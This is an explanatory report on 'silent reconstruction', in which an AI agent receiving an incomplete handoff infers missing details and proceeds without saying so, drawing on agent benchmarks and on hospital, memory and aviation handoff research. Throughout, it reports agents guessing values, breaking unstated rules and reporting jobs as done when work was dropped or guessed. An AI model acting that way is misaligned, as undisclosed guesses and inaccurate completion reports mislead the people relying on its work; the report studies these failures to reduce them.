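# Silent reconstruction in handoffs between AI systems

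## What a handoff leaves out and what the receiver can do

Silent reconstruction is a failure in handoffs between AI systems. The receiving system lacks a piece of information, infers a plausible value, and continues as if it had been given that value.

Most of these systems are AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model (LLM), a model that produces text in reply to text. The model chooses a step, carries it out through a software tool such as a web search or an order form, reads the result and chooses again. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Everything the agent has read and written during the task is in its context, the text the model takes in before each step. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once, so it limits the length of this record.

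Some tasks don't fit in one context window, and others go faster when agents work in parallel. In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent plans a search and starts several subagents, each with its own context window. The subagents condense what they find and send it back. On Anthropic's own internal test, using models from mid-2025, this arrangement outperformed a single agent by 90.2%. However, multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also warns that the design is poorly suited to tasks in which all the agents need the same context.

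In a handoff, one system (the sender) passes work to another (the receiver) through a message, summary, plan or record. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) uses the word both for work divided among agents and for a single long task in which a fresh agent takes over from one whose context window is full. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses it more narrowly, excluding cases where a main agent calls a specialist as a tool and stays responsible for the answer. Information can go missing in those cases too, so the wider sense is more useful here.

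### Why the receiver sees so little

When a main agent delegates a task, the receiver often starts with almost no context. *SmoothAgent* (2026) describes the new context as the subagent's system prompt (its standing instructions) plus the instruction the main agent has just generated. Other kinds of handoff pass on more, and *Facts Without Rules* (2026), a study of what survives such transfers, covers four of them: a summary, a transcript that goes through a separate summarising agent, a verbatim record in shared memory, and a report for some audience.

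Nothing technical forces the sender to be brief. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the new agent sees the entire conversation history unless a developer adds a filter. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends passing only what the subagent needs, to save tokens and time and to lower the risk of leaking sensitive information. It also advises against forwarding users' personal data unless the task explicitly requires it. This advice is sensible, but it also gives a sender a reason to leave out personal details that the receiver may need, such as a user's allergy.

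There is a performance argument for cutting as well. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, write the benefit of replacing the sender's full context M with a message m as

gain = H(M | m) − β · Δ(m)

H(M | m) is the amount of information in the context that the message omits. It counts in the message's favour because less clutter helps the receiver. Δ(m) is the harmful part of this loss, the information about the receiver's result that is in the full context but not in the message, given the instruction the receiver already has. The weight β grows with the receiving model's ability, on the assumption that a stronger model handles clutter better and is harmed more by missing information. A message helps when the first term exceeds the second.

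Yu and colleagues sorted tasks by how much detail an adequate message would need, rather than measuring these quantities directly. They then compared agents that received a message with an agent that worked through the same subtasks with everything in its context. On household tasks in a text simulation, where the receiver needs little more than an object's location, messages raised the success rate by 19.4 percentage points for the weakest of three models and 2.3 points for the strongest. On the hard constraints of a travel-planning task, which link the parts of an itinerary, messages raised the middle model's pass rate by 16.1 points and lowered the strongest model's by 23.3 points. All three models are small or old by current standards. If the pattern holds for stronger models, summaries will become less worthwhile as models improve.

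Handoffs leave out needed information partly because the sender has to guess what the receiver will want. In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), one agent holds a manual and another faces an error code. If the second agent can ask about the code, the first sends the relevant entry. If the first has to write a single message in advance, it must choose what to include without knowing the question. Asking for brevity does not help, since *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) found that a message can be short and still omit what the next agent needs.

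### The lunch order

Suppose a customer asks for 40 lunches for Thursday's meeting, three of them nut-free, delivered by 11:30. The agent that reads this request tells a second agent, which deals with caterers, to "order 40 lunches for Thursday's meeting". The second agent orders 40 standard lunches for noon and reports that lunch is booked.

The delivery time and the nut-free meals are required items. A required item is a fact, limit or instruction that the receiver needs to reliably do the task correctly. An omission is a required item that the sender had, or should have had, but did not include in the message. The definition covers items the sender should have had because a sender that never asked about allergies produces the same message as one that asked and then left out the answer.

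The missing time is a noticeable gap, because no caterer accepts an order without a delivery time. "Order 40 lunches" otherwise reads as a complete instruction, and nothing in it suggests a question about diet, so the missing nut-free meals are an unnoticeable gap. These two terms are used here to organize the evidence and are not an established classification. Whether a gap is noticeable also depends on the context, since an order form with a compulsory allergy field would make the second gap noticeable.

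A similar contrast appears when a user gives an agent incomplete instructions. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools) on 48 computer tasks, with full instructions and with different parts removed. With full instructions, the agents completed 77.0% of runs. When the instructions left out the goal, for instance by naming a file without saying what to produce from it, completion fell to 13.8%. In some of the unfinished runs, the agent had stopped to ask a question, and the experiment gave no replies. When the instructions left out a constraint, such as a ban on opening certain data, the agents completed 77.5% of runs and broke the missing rule in every completed run.

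Huang and colleagues also estimated how much answers to the agents' questions would have helped, by substituting results from fully specified runs wherever an agent had asked. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% for missing goals, and from zero to 3.2% for missing constraints. The agents had hardly asked about the constraints, and it is hard to see what would have prompted them to. The test design probably raised the violation rate, since the environments made forbidden tools readily available. The study involved no second agent, and its published rates cover outcomes and requests, not the values the agents assumed.

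### Six responses to a gap

A receiver that lacks the delivery time can do one of six things:

1. Look the item up, for example in the customer's original request.
2. Ask the sender or the customer.
3. Leave the item blank and say so: prepare the order and report that it still needs a time.
4. Use a flagged assumption, which is an inferred item that the receiver openly marks as inferred: "ordered for noon; the message gave no time".
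5. Drop the dependent work without mention: choose the menus, never arrange delivery, and report the job as done.
6. Fill the gap silently: order for noon and say nothing.

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar set of labels for agents whose users leave something out. Filling silently is silent reconstruction, in which the receiver infers an omitted item and uses it as if it had come with the message, without disclosing this. If the value is wrong and nobody downstream knows that it was a guess, the result is a silent error. Dropping the delivery is just as silent, but anyone who opens the order can see that it is missing, whereas a guessed noon delivery looks like any other.

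The standard menus fit the definition less well, because the receiver may never have treated diet as an open question and so may not have inferred anything. The order still sets a diet that the customer did not choose, and three people cannot eat the food either way.

The receiver can't use every response every time. In the system that Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for its subagents to finish and could not steer them in the meantime, which leaves little room for questions. When a gap is unnoticeable, the receiver has no reason to try any of the available responses, unless its standing instructions tell it to check diets on every order or the sender has left a marked gap. In a marked gap, the sender states that an item is unknown, unchecked or deliberately left out ("dietary needs not checked").

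Agents can often look up missing information, but they sometimes act without it. *ACCORD* (2026) examined 30 failures on each of two benchmarks and found that the agent had acted before getting information it needed in 8 failures on one benchmark and 11 on the other. One agent, told to delete a payment card across several applications, deleted it in one and assumed that no other application stored a card. These agents were working alone, so the missing information was in their environment, not in a message from another agent.

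The clearest example of a filled-in value also involves a user and an agent. In a case from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The agent picks Apple and adds it. When the user names Zeta Corp in the next turn, the agent adds that too but leaves Apple on the list. A second agent, trained to hold back under uncertainty, asks for the company's name.

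Anthropic reports a looser example between agents, in which its lead agent used to send instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The instruction gave no period, and each subagent chose one. Anthropic offers this as an anecdote and doesn't say how often it happened. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of 36 ways in which agent workflows break down, includes missing information from another agent. In its login example, the receiver kept submitting wrong credentials and did not ask for the right ones, though the failed logins at least made the problem visible.

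### Why filling in is not itself the fault

No message states everything, so a receiver that refused to infer anything would be useless. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context do not settle which actions the user wants, and notes that acting on any one reading then requires assumptions. The receiver of the lunch order assumes the food should go to where the meeting is and that "Thursday" means this week, and nobody wants to be asked about either. *LHAW* (2026), a test that removes information from long tasks, classifies a gap as benign when agents can infer the missing part from their surroundings.

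The problem with silent reconstruction is that readers can no longer tell a guess from a given fact. The customer who reads "40 lunches, Thursday, noon" cannot see that the number came from the request and the time from the receiver. Even if the customer had wanted the food at noon, and the guess had done no harm, the record would still not show which entries to check.

### Neighbouring faults

Several other failures produce the same late or wrong lunch and need different repairs.

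Corruption occurs when an item arrives altered, as when 11:30 becomes 1:30. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) passed texts along chains of AI systems and found that the main points of a narrative tended to survive while hedges, quotations and attributions dropped out. A flagged assumption is a kind of hedge, so the next summary may drop the flag. A sender can also mention an instruction but weaken it, for example by presenting a required approval as a formality. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) studies this problem.

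Models also invent values when the sender has left nothing out. *SilentProbe* (2026) gave twelve models access to real online services through forms with up to twenty fields, for a task that needed only three. Two of the models filled in a field whose value they could not have known in every one of their calls, 58 of 58 and 67 of 67. Five others did so in none of 72. The researchers fixed the problem by hiding the irrelevant fields, after which the models filled exactly three on average. A fuller message would not have helped. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, define agent hallucination broadly enough to include both invention and silent filling, and list incomplete goals among the triggers. That definition is too broad for someone who has to repair a handoff.

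Finally, the receiver may get a piece of information and not use it. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) describes cases in which the handoff message correctly recorded an operation as complete, but the receiving model performed it again.

### What a study can observe

Evidence on silent reconstruction comes from three kinds of observation, and they are easy to run together.

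A receiver accepts an incomplete message if it starts work without objecting. A study that records only acceptance does not show that the receiver filled in the missing information. The receiver may look up the delivery time two steps later, flag an assumption in its final report, or never arrange the delivery at all.

A study may observe the value the receiver filled in, such as "noon" in the order or Apple on the watchlist. This is direct evidence of silent reconstruction if someone also checks the receiver's report and finds that it doesn't disclose the addition. The most dependable way to get this evidence is a deletion test, which removes a known item from a message and records what the receiver does. Because the experimenter knows what is missing, they can look for whatever replaced it.

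Or a study may observe only the final outcome. In an experiment that resembles a deletion test, Yu and colleagues removed the location and state of objects from the messages in the household simulation, and the strongest model's success rate fell from 89.5% to 84.3%. The drop shows that the information mattered, but not what the receiver did without it. In the successful runs, the receiver may have searched the rooms or guessed well, and in the failed runs it may have guessed badly or run out of steps. Similarly, a late lunch doesn't show how the caterer handled a missing delivery time, since a caterer can be late even when the order specifies 11:30.

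According to *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, studies of handoffs have mostly measured downstream cost or task completion, neither of which records the value a receiver filled in for missing information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* criticizes communication research in general on similar grounds, arguing that final performance alone cannot show whether a message lacked the information or the receiver misused it.

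## What studies of human handoffs show

Hospital staff hand off patients at every change of shift and every move between wards. *For Residents, by Residents*, a paper on designing a handoff form, cites earlier research indicating that a patient may be handed off 15 times in a five-day stay. Researchers have studied these handoffs closely because omissions can injure patients. The handoffs are also easier to study because hospitals keep a separate record of each patient, which an observer can compare with what the sender said.

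Most of the medical studies only count the missing items and don't examine what the receiver assumed. Better evidence of people filling in missing material comes from memory experiments that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett published in 1932.

### What senders leave out

Dusse, Pütz and colleagues (2021), in *Completeness of the operating room to intensive care unit handover*, observed 97 handoffs from the anaesthesia team to intensive care after planned surgery at a German teaching hospital. One observer ticked off what the sender said on a 55-item checklist and compared it with the anaesthesia record and the patient's chart. The average handoff took 146 seconds. Senders correctly reported complications during the operation in 93.8% of cases and the operation itself in about 83%. They reported allergies in 42%, underlying diseases in 23% and long-term medication in 6%.

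Senders mentioned some rarer conditions more reliably than common ones. They mentioned every case of Parkinson's disease but no case of COPD, a common lung disease that can make it hard to take a patient off a ventilator. Dusse and colleagues suggest that senders saw no need to report common conditions, since intensive care staff consider them anyway.

Handoffs of under two minutes conveyed 24% of the items on average, handoffs of two to three minutes conveyed 40%, and longer ones conveyed 48%. The paper's conclusion also lists interruptions as a cause of missed items, but its regression showed no measurable effect from them.

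These figures probably overstate omissions, as this report uses the term, because the receiving doctor could look up the long-term medication in the file and few patients need all 55 items. Dusse and colleagues did not test what the receivers understood or what they did about an item they hadn't heard.

A simulation in Geneva came closer to measuring how much of the required information doctors pass on. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, studied 30 hospital doctors who each took over four patients, answered calls from a nurse and then handed their patients to a colleague. Three senior doctors agreed on what each outgoing handoff needed to contain. Participants conveyed 51.9% of it on average, with individuals ranging from 16% to 68%. Supervisors, who had 6.5 more years of experience on average, did no better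 than residents (doctors in specialist training). More than half of the handoffs left out what might go wrong overnight and how to respond.

About 63% of what the senders said was not on the experts' list, so a message can be padded and still be incomplete. A different panel might have drawn up a different list, but that is unlikely to explain why the senders left out half of the items.

Huber and colleagues also observed the participants as receivers. All 30 asked questions when they took over their first four patients, but only one summarised the information back to the sender, and only for one patient. A summary lets the sender notice gaps in the receiver's understanding, including those the receiver hasn't noticed and so wouldn't ask about.

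Some omissions are dangerous because the receiver has a default assumption to fill the gap. A patient's code status records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, and they normally do unless instructed otherwise. *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* (Williams, Sebok-Syer and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2014 survey answered by 687 trainee doctors at Stanford's hospital. Only two-thirds said that handoffs consistently mentioned code status for patients who were not "full code", meaning patients with some limit on resuscitation. One trainee recalled a case where the omission "led to confusion when the patient became unstable overnight". Because the two-thirds figure is a share of trainees, it does not show how often code status was left out for individual patients. The survey also did not cover what the night staff had assumed.

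Familiarity with patients can make this worse. Fernandes, Araújo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 44 nursing staff at six Brazilian clinics for *Patient handoff from the perspective of nursing teams in hemodialysis units*. Some saw little need to pass on details because the same patients came in regularly. One technician described a patient who was not receiving heparin, a drug that keeps blood from clotting in the dialysis machine. Nobody had told the technician on the next shift. Two of the clinics had put a plate beside each bed so that staff could see such details even if nobody mentioned them, and a technician described one that read "no heparin".

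### What senders think they conveyed

A sender who knew that something was missing could add it. In *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010) tested whether senders do know. They interviewed first-year doctors on a children's ward in Chicago, where handoffs took place under good conditions, with a dedicated room, a fixed time, a written sheet and senior residents present. Right after the handoff, the sender predicted which points the receiver would name as most important for each patient. The receiver then named those points an hour and a half after the handoff began, with the written sheet available.

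Across 72 patients, senders expected receivers to name an average of 2.6 points per patient, and receivers named 1.6. The receiver did not rank the sender's top point first for 60% of patients, and did not mention it for 40%. The abstract gives only the 60% figure and describes the point as "not successfully communicated", which makes the loss sound larger than it was.

The receivers still felt well prepared. They rated their readiness for the night at 8.8 out of 10, while the senders had guessed 8.0. Asking a receiver whether it has everything it needs may therefore be an unreliable way to check a handoff.

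The researchers compared two interviews and did not analyse what the doctors had said to each other, so a point missing from the receiver's list was not necessarily omitted from the message. The receiver may have forgotten it, or known it and not thought it worth listing.

Receivers named 65% of the tasks, 69% of the if-then advice, and only 38% of the background facts that senders expected them to name. In the lunch order from the previous section, "some of the guests are allergic to nuts" is a background fact, while "order three nut-free meals" is a task. If the pattern holds outside hospitals, it is safer to word the information as a task.

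Arora, in *Informational Packet on Handoff Work*, attributes the senders' overconfidence to two tendencies that psychologists have found in other conversations. Speakers overestimate how clear they have been, and they assume that listeners share their knowledge. The second tendency is stronger among people who know each other well, which fits the accounts from the dialysis clinics.

Losses also build up when information changes hands repeatedly. *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues, 2007) describes a test in which junior doctors passed information about 12 simulated patients through five consecutive handoffs. When the doctors only talked, 2.5% of the information survived. With note-taking, 85.5% survived, and with a printed sheet containing everything, 99% did. If the same share was lost at each handoff, talking alone lost about half of the remaining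 information each time. The scoring counted lost information but didn't measure what the doctors may have put in its place.

*For Residents, by Residents* cites earlier studies which found that half of patient handoff documents became inaccurate or outdated within six hours of an average night shift, mostly because of medication changes. An outdated printed sheet still looks complete, so the receiver has no particular reason to check the line that is now wrong.

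### How receivers fill the gaps

The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation helps explain why a receiver may not notice an omission. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people expect each other to cooperate when they talk, and that cooperative speakers follow several maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more.

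A listener who expects a speaker to give the relevant information can learn from what the speaker leaves out. In Grice's example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy post and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. The teacher must know how good the student is at philosophy and that the reader wants to hear about it, so the reader takes the omission as deliberate and concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

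In a handoff, a receiver using this reasoning assumes that the sender knows the patient and what matters tonight, and so would have mentioned any allergy. When the sender mentions none, the receiver concludes that there is none. Each step is sensible, but the conclusion fails whenever the sender forgot the allergy, never knew about it, or thought it was too obvious to mention.

A receiver can infer less from an omission when senders often leave things out. Suppose that one patient in ten has an allergy and that senders mention 42% of allergies, a rate borrowed from Dusse and colleagues. If a handoff mentions no allergy, the chance that the patient has one falls only from 10% to about 6%, so a receiver who assumes the patient has none is ignoring that remaining 6% chance.

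The same reasoning leads to resuscitation for the patient with no stated code status, heparin for the dialysis patient and standard meals for all 40 guests. In each case the receiver fills the gap with a definite answer without noticing that anything was missing. But Grice described this pattern of reasoning without measuring how often people follow it, and none of the hospital studies above recorded a receiver going through these steps.

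Bartlett's experiments do show what people substituted. In *Remembering* (1932), he described a method he called serial reproduction. One person read a story or looked at a drawing and reproduced it from memory. Each later person did the same with only the previous person's version. Bartlett could then compare every version with the original.

His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story that puzzled his English readers. As people retold it, the story became shorter and more conventional. They dropped details that made no sense to them, added reasons for events that the original had left unexplained, and replaced unfamiliar things with familiar ones. Across his experiments with the story, "canoes" became "boats" and hunting seals became fishing. In the original, something black comes out of a dying man's mouth, but some retellers had him foam at the mouth. In a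 chain of drawings, a stylised owl gradually turned into a cat.

Bartlett concluded that remembering is partly reconstruction. People keep some details and a general impression, and fill in the rest from what they expect such a story to contain. A reader of a late version could not have told which parts were original, because the retellers wrote their additions in the same voice as everything else.

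This is the closest human counterpart to silent reconstruction, but Bartlett's readers had received the detail and then lost or changed it, whereas a receiver with an incomplete message never had it. His readers also had no chart to consult and nobody to ask. Bartlett ran his experiments without the controls or statistics psychologists now expect, and the readers had little at stake. When Gauld and Stephenson (1967) repeated the exercise with individual readers and pressed them to be accurate, the readers made fewer changes. This suggests that people did some of the filling in because they thought the task allowed it, and that an instruction can reduce it.

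Studies of medical handoffs offer only hints of silent reconstruction. In one handoff that Chang and colleagues studied, the sender wanted the receiver to follow up with a case manager to make sure she had spoken to the patient's own doctor. The receiver gave a different reason for the follow-up, which was to make sure nothing was holding up the patient's discharge. A doctor might supply such a reason if nobody had given one, but the receiver might equally have misheard.

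*A Simulation Study on Handoffs and Cross-coverage* (Blondon, 2017) found 42 errors in the outgoing handoffs of 30 doctors in a simulated night shift. Of these, 28 were omissions and 14 were wrong data. Some of the wrong data may have been guesses, but that category would also include misread numbers. A researcher would need to know where each wrong value came from to identify silent reconstruction.

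King, Shambe and Abraham (2023) interviewed 11 nurses at a hospital in St Louis for *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs*. The ward nurses said that the clinicians managing a patient's care rarely contacted them first, so they had to deduce which problems needed action or a call. The interviews show that nurses make such deductions, but not how often they were right or whether anyone else knew about the deductions.

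A sender's guess can also reach the receiver without being marked as a guess. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral (2017), in *What every intensivist should know about handovers in the intensive care unit*, warn that clinicians sometimes describe a patient with an unclear diagnosis as having an established one. Hedges were similarly lost in the chains of AI systems that Ghafouri and Ferrara tested.

### Structured handoffs

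The best-known remedy in medicine is I-PASS, a fixed outline for handoffs. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. Contingency plans tell the receiver what to do if the patient's condition changes. In the synthesis, the receiver summarises the handoff so that the sender can correct it, a step that all but one of the Geneva doctors skipped.

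Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced the I-PASS handoff program to residents at nine hospitals and compared error rates before and after (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries due to errors in care, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Spoken handoffs took about as long as before, and more of them contained the elements the researchers were looking for.

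Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. All nine adopted I-PASS, so there was no concurrent comparison group, and any other improvement made during those months could have contributed to the fall. The rate of non-preventable injuries hardly changed, which suggests that the later patients were not simply at lower risk. But closer supervision or another safety drive could also have reduced preventable errors without affecting those injuries.

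Besides the outline, the programme included communication training, observation of residents at work and a campaign to keep the new habits going. Starmer and colleagues did not test the parts separately, so the trial cannot show how much the receiver's summary contributed. They also did not record assumptions, so fewer errors could mean that doctors had less to guess or that colleagues caught more of the guesses.

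Perez D'Empaire and Amaral call this the best evidence for standardised handoffs, but note that such a complex programme may not transfer easily. They describe the evidence for such mnemonics in general as mostly conflicting or of poor quality.

One study that did include a comparison group found a smaller gain, although it measured something different. *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, a pilot study, covered staff who replace each other during an operation. At the start, they omitted about 17% to 18% of the information. In the group that then used a checklist, omissions fell to 14.0% among circulating staff, who fetch supplies, and 12.1% among scrub staff, who pass instruments. In the group without a checklist, the figures were 16.9% and 15.0%. The checklist therefore seems to have reduced omissions by about three percentage points, whereas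 a before-and-after comparison of the scrub staff who used it would have suggested a reduction of six.

### Repeating the message back

In air traffic control, a pilot has to repeat the safety-critical parts of an instruction, such as an altitude or a runway, and the controller has to listen and correct any mistake. This procedure, called read-back, works well against mishearing because the controller knows what the pilot should repeat.

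That knowledge can also cause errors, since people tend to hear what they expect. Monan's NASA report *The Hearback Problem* (1988) examined incidents in which a pilot repeated an instruction wrongly and the controller didn't correct it. The incidents were reported voluntarily, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. When it does, both sides are more confident than they would have been if the pilot hadn't repeated the instruction.

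A correct read-back can also fail to prevent a misunderstanding. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM crew received a clearance for the route to fly after take-off, but not permission to take off. As the aircraft began to move, the first officer read the route back correctly and added words to the effect that they were now at take-off. The controller, who could not see the runway through the fog, thought the aircraft was waiting in position. The KLM aircraft hit another airliner, and 583 people died.

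The permission was missing from the clearance, so it was missing from the read-back as well. Each side had filled in what the other meant. The crash had several causes, including radio interference that blocked part of the controller's reply, but it illustrates that repeating a message doesn't reveal what the message left out, whether the receiver is a human or an AI. If the caterers' agent repeats "40 lunches for Thursday's meeting", the read-back matches the request but still omits the nut-free meals. The sender would be more likely to notice the omission if the agent said "40 standard lunches", because that states the agent's assumption.

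Clinicians report more checking in handoffs than observers find. Two-thirds of the Stanford trainees said that handoffs consistently included a check of understanding. In *Critcomms*, a survey of Scottish ambulance clinicians, 51% said that the staff who received their patients read the information back. But *End-of-shift surgical handover*, which coded 208 patient handoffs at two hospitals, found no read-backs. The settings differ, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in practice. Still, a team that wants to know whether its receivers confirm what they heard should probably observe the handoffs rather than rely on asking them.

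### What carries over to AI systems

An AI agent that receives a written message has the exact words in its context and doesn't have to remember a conversation from two hours ago, so the 2.5% that survived five spoken handoffs is a poor guide to what agents lose. The printed sheet is a closer comparison as long as each agent forwards the original text. If each agent writes a new summary, the process looks more like Bartlett's chain, and the losses would have to be measured.

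Agents don't get tired at the end of a shift, but they do work under pressure to be brief, which may affect their messages in a similar way. The short handoffs in the German study were also the least complete.

Fear of asking questions is another problem in human handoffs that only partly carries over to AI agents. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral list a hierarchical culture that discourages questions among the barriers to a good handoff, and Williams and colleagues found recurring themes of blame and shame in the trainees' comments. An agent has no reputation to protect, but it may still be unable to ask because it has no way to reach the sender, as with the subagents that Anthropic described.

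The largest difference between human and AI handoffs may be what the receiver has besides the message. A doctor who hears nothing about allergies can open the chart, look at the patient's wristband or ask the patient, and knows from training that allergies matter before giving a drug. Many AI receivers start with a short instruction and little else. The 51.9% from Geneva therefore can't serve as an estimate for agents, or as an upper or lower bound. Even if an agent's message were more complete than a doctor's, the receiver might have fewer ways to recover what was left out.

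Grice's account seems likely to apply to language models too, since they learn from text by people who leave out what they think readers will take for granted. A model that has learned from such text should tend to proceed as if an unmentioned exception doesn't exist. That would fit the experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which agents rarely asked about missing constraints. But the agents may have broken the unstated rules without inferring anything from the silence.

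Human handoffs can also have a benefit, which is easy to overlook when counting omissions. Perez D'Empaire and Amaral describe a study of intensive care patients whose night doctor had not looked after them during the day. Those patients had more tests and more changes of treatment overnight, and fewer of them died. The study shows only an association, but the reviewers suggest that a newcomer may spot problems that the day team has stopped seeing. An AI receiver could bring the same advantage if it has access to the original material and consults it, but not if it has only the sender's message.

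## Judging when a receiver will fill a gap without saying so

Before running a handoff, a developer can estimate the risk of silent reconstruction by looking at the message, the receiver's instructions and tools, and the receiving model. Five conditions appear to raise the risk when a required item is missing.

The evidence for these conditions is uneven, so the table grades each one. "Experiment" means researchers compared runs that differed in that condition. "Cases" means they saw agents fill gaps where the condition was present but did not isolate its effect. "Plausible" means there is a reason to expect the effect but no direct test.

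| Condition | What to check | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to stay within the message | Do the receiver's instructions cover missing items? | Experiment |
| A strong expectation of what the item usually is | Could someone guess the item without reading the message? | Cases |
| Surrounding material that suggests an answer | Would a reader infer the item from the rest of the message? | Plausible |
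| A field that must contain something | Does the form or tool reject a blank? | Cases |
| The choice of model | How does this model handle missing information in tests? | Experiment |

None of this evidence comes from one AI agent writing to another. The studies gave models an incomplete reference text, summary or user request. Even a grade of "experiment" means only that the condition matters in a similar situation.

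### No instruction to stay within the message

When a reference text doesn't answer a question, a language model can often answer anyway from what it learned in training. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) measured how often two models do this and how much an explicit instruction changes the rate.

The pilot used five questions about UK immigration, international education and software. Each had three parts that depended on separate facts. In one, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English test score the course requires, and whether a 70% average is good enough. Mohammadi wrote six reference texts for each question. Three covered one part each, two covered two parts each, and one covered all three. This made 30 cases, and each model answered every case five times.

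The models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, both small by current standards. At first, their instructions said only that they were an advisory assistant and that the reference material followed. Claude Haiku made an unsupported claim about 140 of 196 uncovered parts, or 71%. Llama did so for 161 of 178, or 90%. (The totals differ because they exclude refusals.)

Mohammadi then added an instruction that began "Answer only from the reference material above" and told the models to say when the material did not cover part of what was asked. The rates fell to 0% for Claude Haiku and 6% for Llama. They also fell when a second, stricter model judged the same answers, from 85% to 2% for Claude Haiku and from 93% to 9% for Llama.

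The models could therefore leave gaps unfilled, and mostly did when told to. Without the instruction, the prompt did not specify whether the text was their only permitted source or a supplement to what they already knew. Handoff messages often leave this unclear too. The added instruction has two sentences, although Mohammadi calls it one. One limits the source, and the other explains what to do about a gap. The pilot did not test them separately, so a developer who wants the same effect should include both.

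The instruction led Llama, the weaker model, to withhold an answer on 7% of the parts that the text did cover, while Claude Haiku never did.

The instruction also made the models less likely to overstate the material, though they still sometimes did. One model read that most programmes require a score of 6.5 and answered that the required score was 6.5. A model given the statement "many job sites prohibit bots" concluded that the answer was simply no. With the instruction, the first judge found added or strengthened claims in 2% of Claude Haiku's covered parts, down from 25%, and in 8% of Llama's, down from 26%. The stricter judge found higher rates, but they also fell, from 56% to 17% for Haiku and from 41% to 19% for Llama. In a handoff, a receiver with this fault could turn a sender's "probably" into a fact, even if it uses only the message.

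Mohammadi's pilot counted a claim toward the 71% and 90% even when the model hedged it, as in "I don't know, but it usually depends on X", and even when it happened to be true. Some of the claims may therefore have been flagged assumptions, so the percentages do not measure how often the models filled gaps silently.

The test was also easier than many handoffs. The user asked about each missing item by name, so every gap was noticeable. A model could also finish its task by saying that the text did not cover something, whereas an agent that has to place an order cannot complete it that way.

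The pilot has only 30 cases, all drawn from five questions, and one person both wrote the cases and checked the labels. But the fall in unsupported claims is too large for chance variation between cases to explain. Mohammadi's 95% interval for Claude Haiku's original rate is 55% to 86%, and with the instruction the first judge found no unsupported claims about uncovered parts.

### A strong expectation of what the item usually is

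A receiver is more likely to fill in a missing item if it has a clear expectation of what the item should be. *ACCORD* suggests that agents act on information they have not read because they treat looking it up as optional when they are confident enough in what they expect, even if that expectation doesn't fit the situation.

In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday applications, some agents found the right note or record but wrote code for the format they expected without opening it. Agents also assumed names in the data, such as "card_id" for a field that was actually called "payment_card_id". In both cases, the agent could have read the real content before acting.

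Of the failures counted earlier, 11 came from AppWorld. The researchers sampled only failed runs, so the count doesn't show how often agents in general fail this way. It would also have missed any lucky guesses in runs that succeeded. The eight from the household benchmark are weaker evidence, because a script applied the label whenever the agent had not seen enough of the objects it needed, which doesn't show that the agent assumed anything.

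The researchers also told the agents to inspect content instead of guessing values. With GPT-5-mini, this raised completion from 63.7% to 69.6% on ordinary tasks and from 42.0% to 54.2% on harder ones. Guessing may therefore have caused some of the failures, but the comparison measured only outcomes, not how often the agents guessed. A general instruction to explore the applications before starting did not help on its own, and completion on ordinary tasks fell slightly, to 61.9%.

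Asking the model to criticise its own actions before carrying them out slightly lowered its completion rate, to 60.1% on ordinary tasks and 40.1% on harder ones. The criticism often rested on wrong assumptions of its own, as one would expect if the model was already confident in them.

A separate checking agent worked better. It paused every action that would change something, reread the record so far and queried the applications for missing facts. Together with the instructions to inspect and explore, it raised completion on the harder tasks to 62.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 73.4% to 84.2%. This approach works only if the checker can read the missing information somewhere. If a customer's delivery time exists only in the sender's context, a checker on the receiver's side can notice that the time given has no source but can't find the correct time.

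Cheong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed guessed values directly in *GapLeak*. Their agents had to complete a job application from a summary that left out the applicant's e-mail address, though they could have opened other documents that contained it. Three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, submitted a guessed address in every run. When the summary included the address, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed every run correctly, so the omission caused their failures.

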